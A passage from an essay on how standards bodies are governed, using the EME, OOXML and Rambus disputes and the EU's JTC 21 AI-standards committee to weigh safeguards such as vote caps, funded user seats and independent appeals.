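The EFF had one vote, the same as Netflix. But Netflix could also move its films to an app if the web didn't protect them. The browser makers could ship EME whatever the W3C decided, and the main browsers already supported it by 2017. Berners-Lee defended his decision by arguing that people would watch protected video anyway and that EME gave them more privacy than apps or the older plug-ins. He was probably right that refusing to approve EME would not have stopped copy protection. But the W3C could have made the promise not to sue a condition of its approval, and the companies evidently wanted that approval.

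One of the critics' fears soon came true on a small scale. A browser needs a licensed module to play most protected video, and in 2019 Google refused to license its module to a developer building an open-source browser.

### Would the usual remedies have worked?

The table shows how seven common safeguards would probably have changed the three disputes.

| Safeguard | OOXML | Rambus | EME |
|---|---|---|---|
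| **New members wait six months to vote** | Stops the Swedish recruits | No effect | No effect |
| **Limit on each interest's share of votes** | Probably reverses Sweden's vote | No effect | Uncertain |
| **Funded seats for users** | Little effect | No effect | Little effect, since the EFF had a seat |
| **A written answer to every public comment** | Slows approval | No effect | Little effect |
| **Appeals to an independent panel** | Might have changed the result | No effect | Little effect, since no rule was broken |
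| **Two independent implementations** | Delays approval | No effect | No effect, since several browsers had it |
| **Free patent licences as a condition of joining** | No effect | Prevents the royalties | No effect |

A limit on each interest's share of the vote would have changed the Swedish result. If Microsoft's 25 supporters had held a third of the votes between them and the other nine members two-thirds, the vote would have been 33% in favour, 44% against and 22% abstaining. But somebody has to decide which interest each member represents, which is difficult when Microsoft's partners were separate companies and some also worked with IBM. The decision is much easier if members have to state their employers and clients.

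JTC 21's members don't have to take part publicly. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the EU's highest court had not yet decided whether the public has a right to participant lists and minutes. The IETF has published its participant lists for years, and companies still send many people.

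The EU also pays four groups to take part in setting standards. Each year it gives an average of €1.37 million to a consumer group, €833,000 to an environmental group, €366,000 to the trade unions and €1.65 million to a small-business group. This money covers work on all standards, from toys to lifts, so the unions can afford perhaps three or four specialists in total. None of the four groups can vote, but a representative of the small-business group leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, which probably gives it more influence than a single vote would. The groups still report that the work takes too long and costs too much.

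Public comment, which European drafts already go through, costs much less. But a committee with no duty to reply can treat thousands of comments as Geneva's delegates did. A written reply gives the car buyer a reason she can challenge, and a weak reason embarrasses the committee.

An appeal is useful only if the people who hear it didn't make the decision. The four OOXML appeals could proceed only if two-thirds of the members of ISO's and IEC's management boards supported them, and the EFF had to appeal to the same members who wanted EME. A small panel of outsiders could have heard both cases at little cost, if the W3C had first set rules for the panel to apply.

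A requirement for independent implementations would have caused problems for Microsoft. By August 2008, according to *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*, the approved version of OOXML differed substantially from the one in Office 2007, so even Microsoft's product didn't follow the new standard. The same requirement would not have helped the EFF, because the companies that wanted EME were also the ones that built it.

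### Should implementers have the largest say?

The European Commission defends industry's central role in JTC 21 by arguing that the work needs engineers who understand the technology and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. It also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, since those rules would exclude every company that supplies AI systems.

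The argument for involving implementers is strong when the question is whether a rule can work. A committee without engineers might require agents to get a fresh signature for every message and discover later that this makes a simple purchase take ten minutes. Implementers also have to pay for mistakes, so they have a reason to read the draft carefully.

The argument is weaker when it comes to who should gain from a rule, because the shop knows better than the courier what a late delivery costs.

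A standards body could therefore let implementers block a rule only if they publish evidence showing that it is unworkable or costs more than it is worth. Suppose developers object that honouring a quote for 24 hours would cost sellers $10 per deal. The committee could ask for the sales records behind that figure, have someone independent check them, and compare the cost with the $30 that buyers would save.
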